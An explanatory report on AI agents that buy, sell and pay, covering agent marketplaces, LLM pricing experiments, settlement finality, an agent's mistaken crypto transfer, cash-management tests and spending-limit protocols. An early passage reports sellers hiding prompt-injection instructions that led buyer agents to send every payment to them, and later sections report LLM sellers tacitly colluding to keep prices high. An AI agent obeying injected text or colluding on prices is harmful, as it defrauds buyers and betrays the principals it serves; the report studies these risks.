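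In a market like this, a business gains more from answering sooner than from improving what it sells. Agents would also be pushed to skip checks, even if no principal told them to be careless. If one seller's agent takes an extra half second to confirm that an item is in stock or to screen the buyer for fraud, and a rival's agent doesn't, the careful seller loses most of its sales. A marketplace could hold all offers for a few seconds and deliver them together, but that might not be enough for weak models, which can favor an offer because of its position in the list. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third of three identical businesses 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

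The simulation also shows how a weakness in one model can affect a whole market. Some businesses hid false instructions in their descriptions, a technique known as prompt injection. Buyers running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the dishonest business, but the technique had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If most buyers in a real market ran on one vulnerable model, a seller could manipulate them with a single text that works on that model.

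### Sellers that keep prices high

The Amazon sellers' programs multiplied prices without regard to profit. Agents that do pursue profit can harm buyers by settling on high prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, typically because each expects the others to cut their prices if it does.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language-model agents can quickly arrive at prices above the competitive level by themselves. Two agents set prices at the same time, round after round. They saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion or price wars. According to Lee, the agents ran on GPT-4 for 300 rounds. Small changes in wording affected the prices, which were higher when the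 instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal than when they mentioned that a lower price can sell more units.

To test whether the agents were avoiding price wars, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This result is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, because a model's stated reason may not have produced its choice.

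Lee extended the experiment to four sellers. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply, and the share of buyers who choose seller i at price pᵢ is:

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ) / 0.25) ÷ [1 + the sum of exp((2 − pⱼ) / 0.25) over all four sellers j]

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to buy nothing. When a seller raises its price, some of its buyers switch to rivals and others stop buying. Its profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ. If each seller sets the best price for itself given the others' prices, all four charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they act as a single monopolist, they charge 2.05 and each earns 0.20. Each then has an incentive to undercut the others. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and reduces the others' profits to 0.08 each.

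Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. In the collusion index below, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed in the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers in the market | Collusion index (mean) | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
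|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The all-GPT market had the highest prices of all, although it looks competitive on the index alone. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. This resembles the booksellers' loop, but it is slower.

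In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Buyers overpaid, and each seller earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition, even though every agent was instructed to maximize profit.

The sellers that kept prices higher did not earn the most in the mixed markets either. When two Gemini agents sold alongside two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. The DeepSeek agents earned more, and the Gemini agents mostly did not move to close the price gap. Lee points out that an investigator looking for the seller that led prices up would therefore find one that gained relatively little.

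### Do varied models and better reasoning help?

One could object that real markets contain many different models, and that newer models reason better than those in most of these experiments.

Variety should help with errors that copies of one model share, but its effect on prices is less clear. Across Lee's combinations, mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more than either model did alone. The market with one seller of each kind was far more competitive, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. This is the best evidence for variety, but it is not strong, because after correcting for the seven mixtures tested, the result was statistically significant on one test and not on another.

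That market also rarely settled. Of the 100 runs with at least one GPT seller, only 11 settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep the other two from settling. A market with more kinds of agent is more likely to include an unstable one.

*Institutional AI* (2026), as Lee summarizes it, tested pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices, with the sellers running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

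Agents built on different models can also depend on the same data or services. Many of the firms that stopped trading shares on 6 May did so together, even though they had set their pauses to respond to different combinations of market signals. Agents from competing developers may read the same price feed or pay through the same company. If the facilitator that handles most x402 payments on Base failed or slowed down, the agents using it would detect the problem at once, whoever built them, and might all react.

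Better reasoning would probably prevent some of the more absurd outcomes. A capable model can tell that a book about flies is not worth $23 million, if something prompts it to consider the question. Better reasoning may do less to prevent tacit collusion, which is profitable for the sellers. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that human managers with higher cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills undercut rivals more and earned less. If models behave similarly, buyers might pay more when agents are more capable.

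Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best in the Microsoft market, but its bias towards first offers was also among the strongest. Newer models may do better. But reasoning takes time, so where the first offer wins, a seller has a reason to choose an agent that reasons less.

### From simulations to real markets

These experiments show what agents can do under stated conditions, but they cannot show how often agents will do it in practice, because that depends on which agents firms use, what instructions firms give them and how closely firms monitor them.

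Real markets have some protections that the simulations lack. Agents in the Microsoft market did not learn from earlier purchases, whereas a real customer might stop using an agent that keeps buying bad meals. In Lee's market, no new seller could enter to undercut the others, and the same four agents stayed for all 200 rounds. A real manager might replace an agent that was losing money, although the Amazon sellers took a long time to step in.

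Other omissions also lead the simulations to understate the risk. Each has a single market, but on 6 May selling spread from futures to shares because traders bought futures and sold shares. The simulations also simplify payment. In the Microsoft market, an agent pays by sending a message that accepts an offer, and Lee's agents only set prices. The simulations leave out wallets that run out of money and banks that need cash quickly.

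There is some evidence from real trade, but it concerns older software. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That fits the idea that interaction between the programs matters. Nobody can yet do a similar study of agents that pay one another, because so little of their trade is known to be genuine.

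## Finality and liquidity in settlement systems

In a real payment system, unlike in the simulated markets, an agent's decision leads to a transfer, so it matters whether anyone can reverse that transfer. It also matters whether the payer has enough money at the time, because a late payment can leave the recipient unable to make its own payments.

### When a payment becomes final

Finality is the point after which nobody can revoke a settled payment. In a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, the sending bank submits an instruction, which it can usually withdraw while it waits in a queue. Once the system confirms that the bank has enough money in its account at the central bank, it debits that account and credits the receiving bank's account. The payment is then normally final.

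This finality comes from the law. The central bank could easily reverse the entries on its computers, and a court might once have ordered it to do so. Under the "zero-hour" rules that some European countries had, a bankruptcy took effect from the start of the day the court declared it, so a liquidator could reclaim payments the failed bank had made that morning. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for payments in the systems it protects.

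Banks want finality because they pass the money on. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $10 million at nine o'clock and B uses it to pay Bank C at ten. If someone reverses A's payment at noon, B is $10 million short and may try to get its own payment back from C. An agent that sells a dataset also needs final payment before it sends the file, because it cannot take the data back.

A blockchain payment has technical finality once reversing it has become too difficult or expensive. On Bitcoin, a reversal becomes more expensive with each new block of transactions but never impossible. On Ethereum, the operators put up deposits and vote on each block, and after about 13 minutes a reversal would cost at least a third of them their deposits. On Base, Coinbase puts the transactions in order and confirms each one within about two seconds. Base records them on Ethereum only later, and the seller relies on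 Coinbase until that record is final.

Even technical finality depends on which software the operators agree to run. In 2016, after an attacker drained about $50 million from an investment fund on Ethereum, most operators adopted new software that moved the coins to where investors could reclaim them. The reversal took a month and split the network in two, and nobody would repeat it for a mistaken payment of a few thousand dollars.

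After a payment is final, the payer may still have a legal claim to get the money back as a new payment. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the transfer. Some of the lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank won its case only on appeal, in September 2022. Citibank knew whom to sue, but a payment on a blockchain goes to an address whose owner may be anonymous.

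The table gives the usual position for each way to pay. National laws and network rules differ in the details.

| Way to pay | When final | Who can reverse it | Within what time | At whose cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | When the period for disputes ends | The buyer's bank, after a complaint | Often about 120 days | Usually the merchant, who also pays a fee |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | Usually nobody without the payee's consent | The payer's bank can ask for a return, but the payee can refuse | The payer, although some countries make banks refund fraud victims |
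| RTGS | When the system makes the entries | Nobody; the sender can ask for the money or sue | A lawsuit can take years | The sending bank, until it recovers the money |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to about 15 minutes, depending on the blockchain | Nobody; the payee can send a new payment, and some issuers can freeze tokens | No standard procedure | The payer |

A fast payment can still be reversed. A card purchase takes seconds at the checkout, but the buyer can dispute it months later because the merchant carries the risk. A seller of five-cent datasets could not afford that arrangement, since one dispute fee would cancel the income from hundreds of sales.

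### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency and sent about 52.4 million tokens instead. Its developer, writing as pashpashpash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* identifies him as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee.

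Pash had built the agent on OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. He gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and the means to trade. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

Then a technical fault stopped the agent for more than six hours. The agent had tried to call a tool by a name longer than 200 characters, and the language model's provider rejected every request that contained the faulty message. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but this step needs a working model. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed its routine after reading them, but it did not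 learn that the wallet already held a large number of tokens.

A stranger asked an AI agent for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook its whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

ChainCatcher also reports a different theory from a user on X, that the agent may have misread the decimal places and sent 52,439,283 tokens instead of 52,439. Pash's explanation seems more likely if the transfer emptied the wallet, as he says it did, because a decimal error would match the full balance only by coincidence. Solana's public record can confirm what the wallet held before and after the transfer, but not how the agent arrived at the amount.

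Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, while Finance Magnates put them at about $250,000. If 52,439 tokens were worth $320, the full transfer was worth about $320,000. The recipient could not have sold the tokens for any of these amounts, because there were few buyers and each sale lowered the price. The recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000.

The transfer had already settled when Pash learned of it from people tagging him on X. Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone had reversed it. The publicity increased trading in the token, and the fees from that trading helped bring the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day. A company that sends stablecoins to the wrong address would get no such windfall, and the recipient could sell them at close to full value.

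### Delay as a remedy

A hold on unusually large transfers, with a message to Pash, could have given him time to cancel. British banks have been able to do something similar since October 2024, holding a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A hold only helps if it lasts long enough for someone to notice the mistake. If a firm can cancel payments during the hold, its loss becomes:

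Loss = wrong spending per second × (seconds to stop − seconds of hold)

A hold prevents any loss if it lasts at least as long as it takes to stop the agents. The company with 1,000 faulty agents spent $100 a second and lost $90,000 in 15 minutes. A ten-minute hold would have cut that loss to $30,000, and a 15-minute hold would have prevented it.

Holding payments also delays the correct ones. A ten-minute hold on everything keeps $60,000 in transit, and a one-day hold keeps $8.64 million. The sellers have to pay their own suppliers in the meantime, so they must borrow or keep more cash. Holding only suspicious payments ties up much less money, but would miss an agent that sends ordinary amounts to the wrong seller.

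In an escrow arrangement, a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer has received the goods. This only partly suits digital goods, because a program can check that a file arrived and matches a fingerprint the seller published beforehand, but cannot easily tell whether the data are any good. If the buyer's agent makes that judgment, a dishonest buyer can keep the data and refuse to release the payment. Someone would have to resolve the dispute, and for a five-cent purchase that person's time would cost far more than the data.

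Batched settlement collects many small payments and settles them together, as with the signed vouchers described earlier. It reduces fees and lets payments in opposite directions cancel out. If one company owes another $100 and is owed $90, only $10 has to move. The seller can also correct an error before the batch settles. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges could cancel trades partly because the money for them had not yet moved.

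But a seller who delivers now and collects later is giving credit. If each of the 1,000 agents buys from the same seller and settles hourly, the buyers owe up to $360,000 just before settlement, and the seller loses it if they cannot pay. The seller can remove most of this risk by asking for a deposit that covers an hour's purchases, but the deposit then sits idle, much like money in a hold.

### Three banks waiting for one another

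Banks face this choice between credit and waiting every day. Intraday liquidity is the money a bank needs during the day to make its payments as they fall due. In an RTGS system, the bank needs the full amount of each payment at the moment it settles. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025, BIS Working Paper 1310) describes the two main decisions of a bank's cash manager: how much money to secure at the start of the day, and how quickly to send payments. A bank can borrow from the central bank by pledging securities as collateral, which it then cannot use elsewhere. It can also wait for incoming payments and use that money to make its own, which is called recycling.

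Suppose three banks, A, B and C, start the day with nothing in their central bank accounts. A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. Borrowing $10 million for the day costs a bank $500, and delaying a payment until the afternoon costs its sender $300.

If A borrows in the morning and pays B, B can pay C and C can pay A, which then repays its loan. The $10 million loan has settled $30 million in payments at a total cost of $500. A bears the whole cost, so each bank would prefer another to go first.

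If all three wait until the afternoon, each loses $300 and one still has to borrow, for a total cost of $1,400. If all three pay at the same moment in the morning, none receives money in time to reuse it, so each must borrow $10 million and the total cost is $1,500. Either way, the total is about three times the cost of paying in sequence.

More money doesn't always help. If each of the three banks has $6 million, they have $18 million in total, but none can make its $10 million payment. This situation is called gridlock. Many RTGS systems have software that looks for queued payments that offset each other and settles them together. It could settle all three payments without any loan, but only if the banks have submitted them to the system instead of keeping them in their internal queues.

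Canada's system, Lynx, has such a mechanism. *From LVTS to Lynx* (Desai, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared Lynx with the system it replaced and found that Lynx used liquidity more efficiently but that most banks' payments took slightly longer. That trade-off seems reasonable for a few large payments, but if an agent's payment is valid for only a minute or two, the extra delay could make it fail.

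Human cash managers have the same reason as software to delay payments. Some systems counter these delays by requiring banks to send a certain share of the day's payments by set hours. The danger with agents is that many may apply the same waiting rule, or release their payments on the same signal, before anyone notices the pattern.

### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a general-purpose language model could do a cash manager's job. They gave OpenAI's o3 short scenarios through the ChatGPT website, without special training or details of any particular payment system. They ran each main scenario ten times, in a new session each time.

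In the first scenario, the bank has $10 and two pending payments of $1 each, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", and when they changed the amounts to thousands, millions or billions of dollars.

They also varied the chance of the urgent payment. The model still held back both small payments in all ten runs at every probability from 50% down to 0.5%, in nine runs at 0.25% and in seven at 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in this. It may also be too much caution. Holding the payments delays $2 for certain. Sending them leaves $8, so the whole $10 is late if the urgent payment arrives. With p as the probability of the urgent payment, waiting pays only if

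p × $10 × k > $2

where k is how many times worse it is to delay an urgent dollar than an ordinary one. At a probability of 50%, k must exceed 0.4, which is almost certainly true. At 0.5% it must exceed 40, and at 0.1% it must exceed 200. The prompt gave no costs, so the model's answer was not necessarily wrong, but it hardly responded to a large change in the odds.

The second scenario added incoming money. The bank again has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There is a 90% chance that $2 will come in during the same period and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. In nine of ten runs, the model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment, and in the other it held both. Aldasoro and Desai call the usual choice not fully optimal, and the arithmetic supports this. After sending $1, the bank has $9 and needs the incoming $2 to cover an urgent payment. If it sent $2 instead,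 it would have $8, and the same incoming $2 would bring it to exactly $10. Sending the $2 payment therefore settles twice as much money at the same risk.

In the third scenario, the model had to choose how much money to secure before the day began, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was already waiting to be sent, and delaying it would cost 1%. There was a 90% chance that the bank would also need to make an urgent $10 payment in the second period, and delaying that would cost 1.5%. The bank had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the first two periods. In the third period, it would have to borrow at a higher rate to make any payments it still could not cover.

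The model chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Five dollars is sensible because, if both incoming payments arrive, the bank can make its first payment and still have $10 for the urgent one. But the summary of the model's reasoning gives the probability of having to borrow as 0.00045, which counts only the case where both incoming payments fail. The bank would be short if either failed, so the chance that it couldn't make an urgent payment on time is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%. Five dollars is still a sensible choice at that probability, because another $5 would cost more than it saves on average. But a bank that relied on the model's figure would underestimate its risk by a factor of 40.

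The model took about five seconds to reason through the first scenario, ten for the second and 55 for the third. That is fast enough to assist a cash manager, but too slow to decide on each payment when there are several a second.

Aldasoro and Desai also asked ChatGPT's agent mode to complete an online form of multiple-choice questions by itself. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent completed the form in one go and tended to refer the suspicious cases to a person.

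These tests show that a language model can give plausible advice on small, clearly described problems. They don't compare its choices with those of working cash managers, who have hundreds of payments to consider. The more important limit for settlement systems is that the tests involved only one agent, which, as Aldasoro and Desai note, considered only its own costs. In the three-bank example, the agent's caution in the first scenario would be harmful if every bank shared it. Each bank would hold its payments, receive less than it expected, and then have more reason to hold on to its cash. In a later policy brief, Aldasoro and Desai call for simulations with many agents before banks use such systems widely.

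### Tests with many agents

Desai has since co-written a conference paper on how such agents affect one another, *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The clearest published results on the danger of shared caution come from a related setting. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated bank runs and other situations in which protecting oneself can hurt everyone.

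In the bank-run test, 15 depositors, all using the same language model, decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank paid from its cash first, then sold assets at a discount. It could survive if enough depositors stayed, but it failed in 77% of the episodes, and with four of the seven models it failed every time. In another test, lenders decided whether to demand repayment or extend their loans, and the borrower failed in 83% of the episodes, although no agent in either test had instructions to cause harm.

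A depositor that withdraws early and a bank that pays late are both trying to keep cash on hand while they can. However, the failure rates don't apply to payment systems. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, ran only five episodes for each model in each setting, and did not let the agents communicate in the basic version.

When depositors could form a coalition and commit to leaving their money in the bank, the failure rate fell to 26%. Commitments worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals. This gives some support to rules that require banks to send part of their payments early in the day, since those rules also commit banks early.

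Agents can also strain a system by needing money at the same time. In *AgentBank*, Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) designed a blockchain-based bank that pools the deposits of many agents. Payments between its customers change only their balances, so the bank needs cash only when money leaves. If its reserve is too small to cover an outgoing payment, the payment joins a queue and expires if it waits too long.

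Xiang and colleagues simulated how large the bank's shared reserve must be compared with the money that agents would need in separate wallets. With 1,000 agents whose needs are independent, the reserve is 22% as large, because some agents spend while others are idle. The figure rises to about 40% when the correlation between any two agents' demand is 0.05, to 64% at 0.2, and to 88% at 0.5, where pooling saves very little. The researchers had to invent the spending patterns because so much of the recorded x402 traffic is not genuine. No one has measured the real correlation, and a bank that underestimated it would run short when its customers most wanted to pay.

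### Nights, weekends and sudden peaks

Agents can pay at any hour, but many RTGS systems close at night and at weekends. Britain's, for example, runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days, but India's has run around the clock since December 2020.

Suppose a British bank serves the 1,000 agents and all their payments go to customers of other banks. The RTGS system is closed for 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. At $100 a second, the agents spend $21.6 million in that time. An instant payment system can deliver the money to the sellers at once, but the agents' bank must either set the money aside on Friday or owe it to the sellers' banks until Monday.

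Banks are experimenting with settling payments on weekends. On Saturday, 5 September 2026, DBS and Citi settled a cross-border dollar payment within minutes on a shared ledger that Swift, the bank messaging network, launched in July with 17 banks. Such a payment would typically have waited until Monday (Pratt, 2026). The transaction was only the second live one on the ledger.

Longer settlement hours reduce the need to hold money over a weekend, but they remove a regular pause in which staff can compare records and find errors. If only a weekday daytime team can stop a fault, one that starts on Friday night could keep moving money until Monday.

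A bank can also run short when the assets behind its deposits are hard to sell. Xiang and colleagues compared two investments for a simulated bank. US Treasury-bill funds pay out only on business days, so the bank needed a cash reserve of 20% of deposits to settle 99% of payment value immediately. With Aave's USDC lending market on the Ethereum blockchain, which never closes, it needed only 5% in normal times. But that market froze in April 2026 after an attack on another project. The money available for withdrawal fell from $534 million on 18 April to less than $25,000 over the next four days. In a simulation of that period, agents that kept all their money in the market failed to make 4.8% of their payments by value, even without unusual withdrawals.

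Sudden peaks cause a different kind of delay. A system that can process 1,000 payments a second might normally receive 600. If many agents react to the same event and send 5,000 a second for one minute, 240,000 payments will be waiting at the end of that minute, and the last one will wait four minutes. The x402 payment in the earlier example was valid for only 106 seconds, so many payments with that limit would expire in the queue. If the agents retried, they would prolong the congestion.

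The strain may also continue after the technical problem ends. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) simulated a payment outage with customers and merchants that followed programmed behavior. The share of payments that succeeded was lowest during the outage, but customers' avoidance of the system peaked later and faded slowly. Software could return to the system faster than people do, or keep avoiding it until someone changed a setting.

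The most dangerous peak is a run on the institution that holds the agents' money. If a bank has lost part of its assets and keeps paying in full, the customers who remain at the end recover

1 − loss ÷ (1 − share already paid)

of their money. With a 5% loss, they recover 90% if half of the claims have already left in full, and only 50% if nine-tenths have. Every customer therefore has a reason to withdraw first.

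Xiang and colleagues assumed that automated customers would typically react to news of a loss within a minute and human customers within six hours. The reserve covered only part of the deposits, so the customers who reacted fastest were enough to empty it. Automated customers emptied it in 27 seconds, and human customers in 2.6 hours. The exact times depend on the assumptions, but a manager who had to call a meeting before pausing withdrawals would almost certainly be too late to stop automated customers.

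The proposed solution is a fixed rule under which the bank pays all customers the same reduced share as soon as it records a loss. With a 5% loss, everyone gets 95%. The rule works only if the bank records the loss quickly. In the simulation, human customers recovered 93.4% when the bank recorded the loss one minute late. When it was 30 minutes late, they recovered 90.2%, about the same as without the rule.

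## Limits checked before the money moves

A program can also apply fixed rules before any money leaves the payer. It compares each proposed payment with limits the principal set in advance, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved sellers, and refuses any payment outside them. This takes a fraction of a second, so the program can check every payment even when an agent makes them too fast for a person to review.

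### The model proposes and fixed rules decide

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, a language model works out what the principal wants, compares offers and proposes a payment. In the authorization layer, software checks the proposal against the mandate, the spending limits and legal requirements such as sanctions lists. If the proposal fails, the software rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision. In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out the approved instruction without changing it.

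As described earlier, a language model may propose a payment, but only fixed rules, written by people, determine whether it goes through. A machine-learning system that looks for fraud can also contribute, as long as a fixed rule determines the outcome. For example, the system could give each payment a risk score, and a rule could block every payment that scores above 90.

Developers could instead try to make the language model more predictable by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls how much its output varies. Davidovic and Tourpe do not think this is enough for authorization. A low temperature does not guarantee the same answer every time, and it gives an auditor no rule to check individual payments against.

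If a fixed rule contains a mistake, the software repeats it with every payment. If someone enters a limit of $2,000 instead of $20, the software will approve every $1,900 payment.

### What the user, the agent and the shop sign

Google's AP2 protocol is one way to build the authorization layer. AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the items, and a payment mandate covers the way to pay for them. Each begins as an open mandate, which sets conditions for a future purchase, and ends as a closed mandate, which fixes the details of one actual purchase. (An earlier version of AP2 had a separate "intent mandate" for purchases while the user was away.)

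Suppose a shopper wants running shoes for under $100 and lets an agent buy them overnight. The shopper first reads the conditions and signs the open mandates on a screen that no AI agent controls, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. Otherwise, a misled agent could show the shopper one set of conditions and submit another.

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from a payments company, describes the next steps. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. When the agent finds a pair of shoes, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The parties verifying the purchase then check the closed mandates against every condition the shopper signed.

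The shop also signs its offer, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a Google standard for shopping by agents, requires the checkout mandate to include that signed offer. The buyer's signature therefore covers the shop's signature, so if either side later claims a different price, the other can show that the claim is false.

Under AP2, the shop checks that the agent has approval to buy these items. The shop's payment processor checks that the agent may use the shopper's card or other payment method for this checkout. Both then issue receipts, which the parties can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

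Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* lists the limits that an open payment mandate can contain: a budget, an amount range, permitted payees and payment methods, a date range, and rules on how often the agent may repeat a purchase. AP2 does not move money. It was designed for cards first, and Davidovic and Tourpe describe an extension that connects it to x402 for stablecoin payments.

### Checks in x402 and in the wallet

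An x402 server, like the one that sold the dataset, can list several ways to pay, and the buyer's software chooses one, according to Fireblocks' *x402 Protocol Reference*. The software then repeats its request with the signed payment attached, so the exchange takes two requests and two replies, as Polygon's *How it works* explains.

The facilitator's checks mainly protect the seller, because the facilitator has no information about how much the buyer wanted to spend that day. The second version of x402 lets developers add their own code to run before and after a payment, so a buyer could use that code to enforce a spending limit. But if the code runs in the same program as the agent, an attacker who takes over the program can skip it.

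A limit is harder to skip if the wallet enforces it. Anyone who has the private key to an ordinary blockchain wallet controls its money, which is why *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares the key to a bearer asset. A scoped permission, by contrast, covers only certain actions, and the person who gave it can withdraw it.

A programmable wallet can limit what an agent's key is allowed to do. A program on the blockchain holds the money and checks every signed instruction against a set of rules. Davidovic and Tourpe cite ERC-6900, an Ethereum standard for these wallets that supports spending limits, limits on the rate of payments, restrictions on payees and approval steps. The owner could allow an agent's key to spend up to $20 a day at three addresses, and later remove the key without moving the money. If the agent signs a $500 payment, the wallet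 rejects it even though the signature is valid.

### Approve the total, then spend vouchers

Mastercard designed its Agent Pay for Machines service to handle large numbers of small payments. In the company's example, a coffee shop owner asks an agent to create a website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and gives the owner a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records the limit. The money can come from a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit.

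The agent then pays with signed vouchers similar to those described earlier. Each supplier submits its vouchers together for settlement in the currency it prefers.

Paying by voucher is fast because the owner approves only once and the money moves later. But someone has to add up the vouchers before the suppliers deliver. Suppose the limit is $400 and each of the four suppliers sees only its own vouchers. Each could accept $400 in vouchers, for a total of $1,600. A system can prevent this by giving each supplier a share of the limit or checking every voucher against a common total. Mastercard also offers a settlement guarantee, which would presumably protect the suppliers, but somebody would still have to pay the extra $1,200.

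### One mandate and four payments

In plain words, a mandate for the research firm's agent might read:

> On 7 October 2026, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., this agent may buy shipping data from Harbor Data and Tide Records. It may spend at most $2 per payment and $50 in total, and make at most ten payments in any 60 seconds.

The firm signs these terms in a form that software can read. After already spending $12.40, the agent proposes these four payments that morning.

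| Time | Payee | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Harbor Data | $0.05 | Approved; total spending rises to $12.45 |
| 10:06 | Tide Records | $3.00 | Refused: above the $2 limit |
| 10:08 | Harbor Data | $0.05 | Refused: the agent has made ten payments in the past 60 seconds |
| 10:12 | Harbor Data Services | $0.05 | Refused: this payee is not on the list |

A tired human reviewer might not notice that Harbor Data Services in the last payment is a different company, but the software detects the mismatch because it compares account numbers or blockchain addresses.

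The agent can retry the third payment after a few seconds. It could also split the second into two payments of $1.50, so the mandate needs a total limit as well. If the agent makes the largest permitted payments at the fastest permitted rate, it spends $20 in each of the first two minutes and reaches the $50 total just after the second minute ends. The firm cannot lose more than $50 under this mandate, even if nobody notices the fault until evening.

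None of these rules would stop the agent from paying Harbor Data $1.90 for a file of random numbers. The payee, amount and rate would all be within the mandate.

### When several agents share a budget

Suppose the firm's agent creates five sub-agents to search for data on different regions and gives each a copy of the $50 limit. If each sub-agent tracks only its own spending, together they can spend $250, even though every payment passes the check. If each then creates five more in the same way, those 25 can spend $1,250.

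AP2 makes this kind of copying harder, because an open mandate works only with the key it names. But the agent could still sign purchases for its sub-agents or share its key with them. A seller that sees only its own sales cannot tell whether the agent has used up its budget elsewhere, so whoever controls the card or wallet must track the agent's total spending.

Even a shared total can fail if agents check it at the same moment. Suppose the sub-agents have spent $49 of the $50, and all five ask to spend $1. If the software reads the total five times before it records any new payment, it finds $1 available each time and approves all five, so the firm spends $54. The excess grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents each see the last ten cents of a budget and spend it, they spend $100 instead of ten cents.

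To prevent this, the software must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, before it handles the next request. The first sub-agent then gets the last dollar, and the software refuses the other four. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol that works this way. The reserved amount counts as spent as soon as the software issues a signature, even if the payment has not reached the blockchain, because the agent could still submit it later. The software releases the money only if signing fails.

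AESP also prevents the copying problem. A sub-agent's limit comes out of what remains of its parent's budget, and the software deducts each payment the sub-agent makes from the parent's budget, so the five sub-agents and their parent can never spend more than $50 in total. The principal must also sign for each new sub-agent.

The budget is one of eight checks in AESP. The others cover the amount of each payment, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of transaction, the balance that would remain, and whether the agent is making its first payment. If a payment fails any check, it goes to a person for review. However, an agent with direct access to the signing software can bypass every check.

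None of the eight checks limits the number of payments per minute, so an agent can spend a whole day's budget within seconds. AESP also counts each currency separately, so an agent with a $50 limit in each of two dollar stablecoins can spend $100. If the principal has signed several mandates for the same agent, a payment has to satisfy only one, and a forgotten mandate with generous terms can allow payments that a stricter one would block.

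### Delay and wrongly blocked payments

Wang has planned a test of AESP with 1,500 artificial requests, of which 1,000 are unauthorized and 500 legitimate. The targets are to block at least 90% of the unauthorized requests and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones, with a median delay under 200 milliseconds. Wang has not reported results yet.

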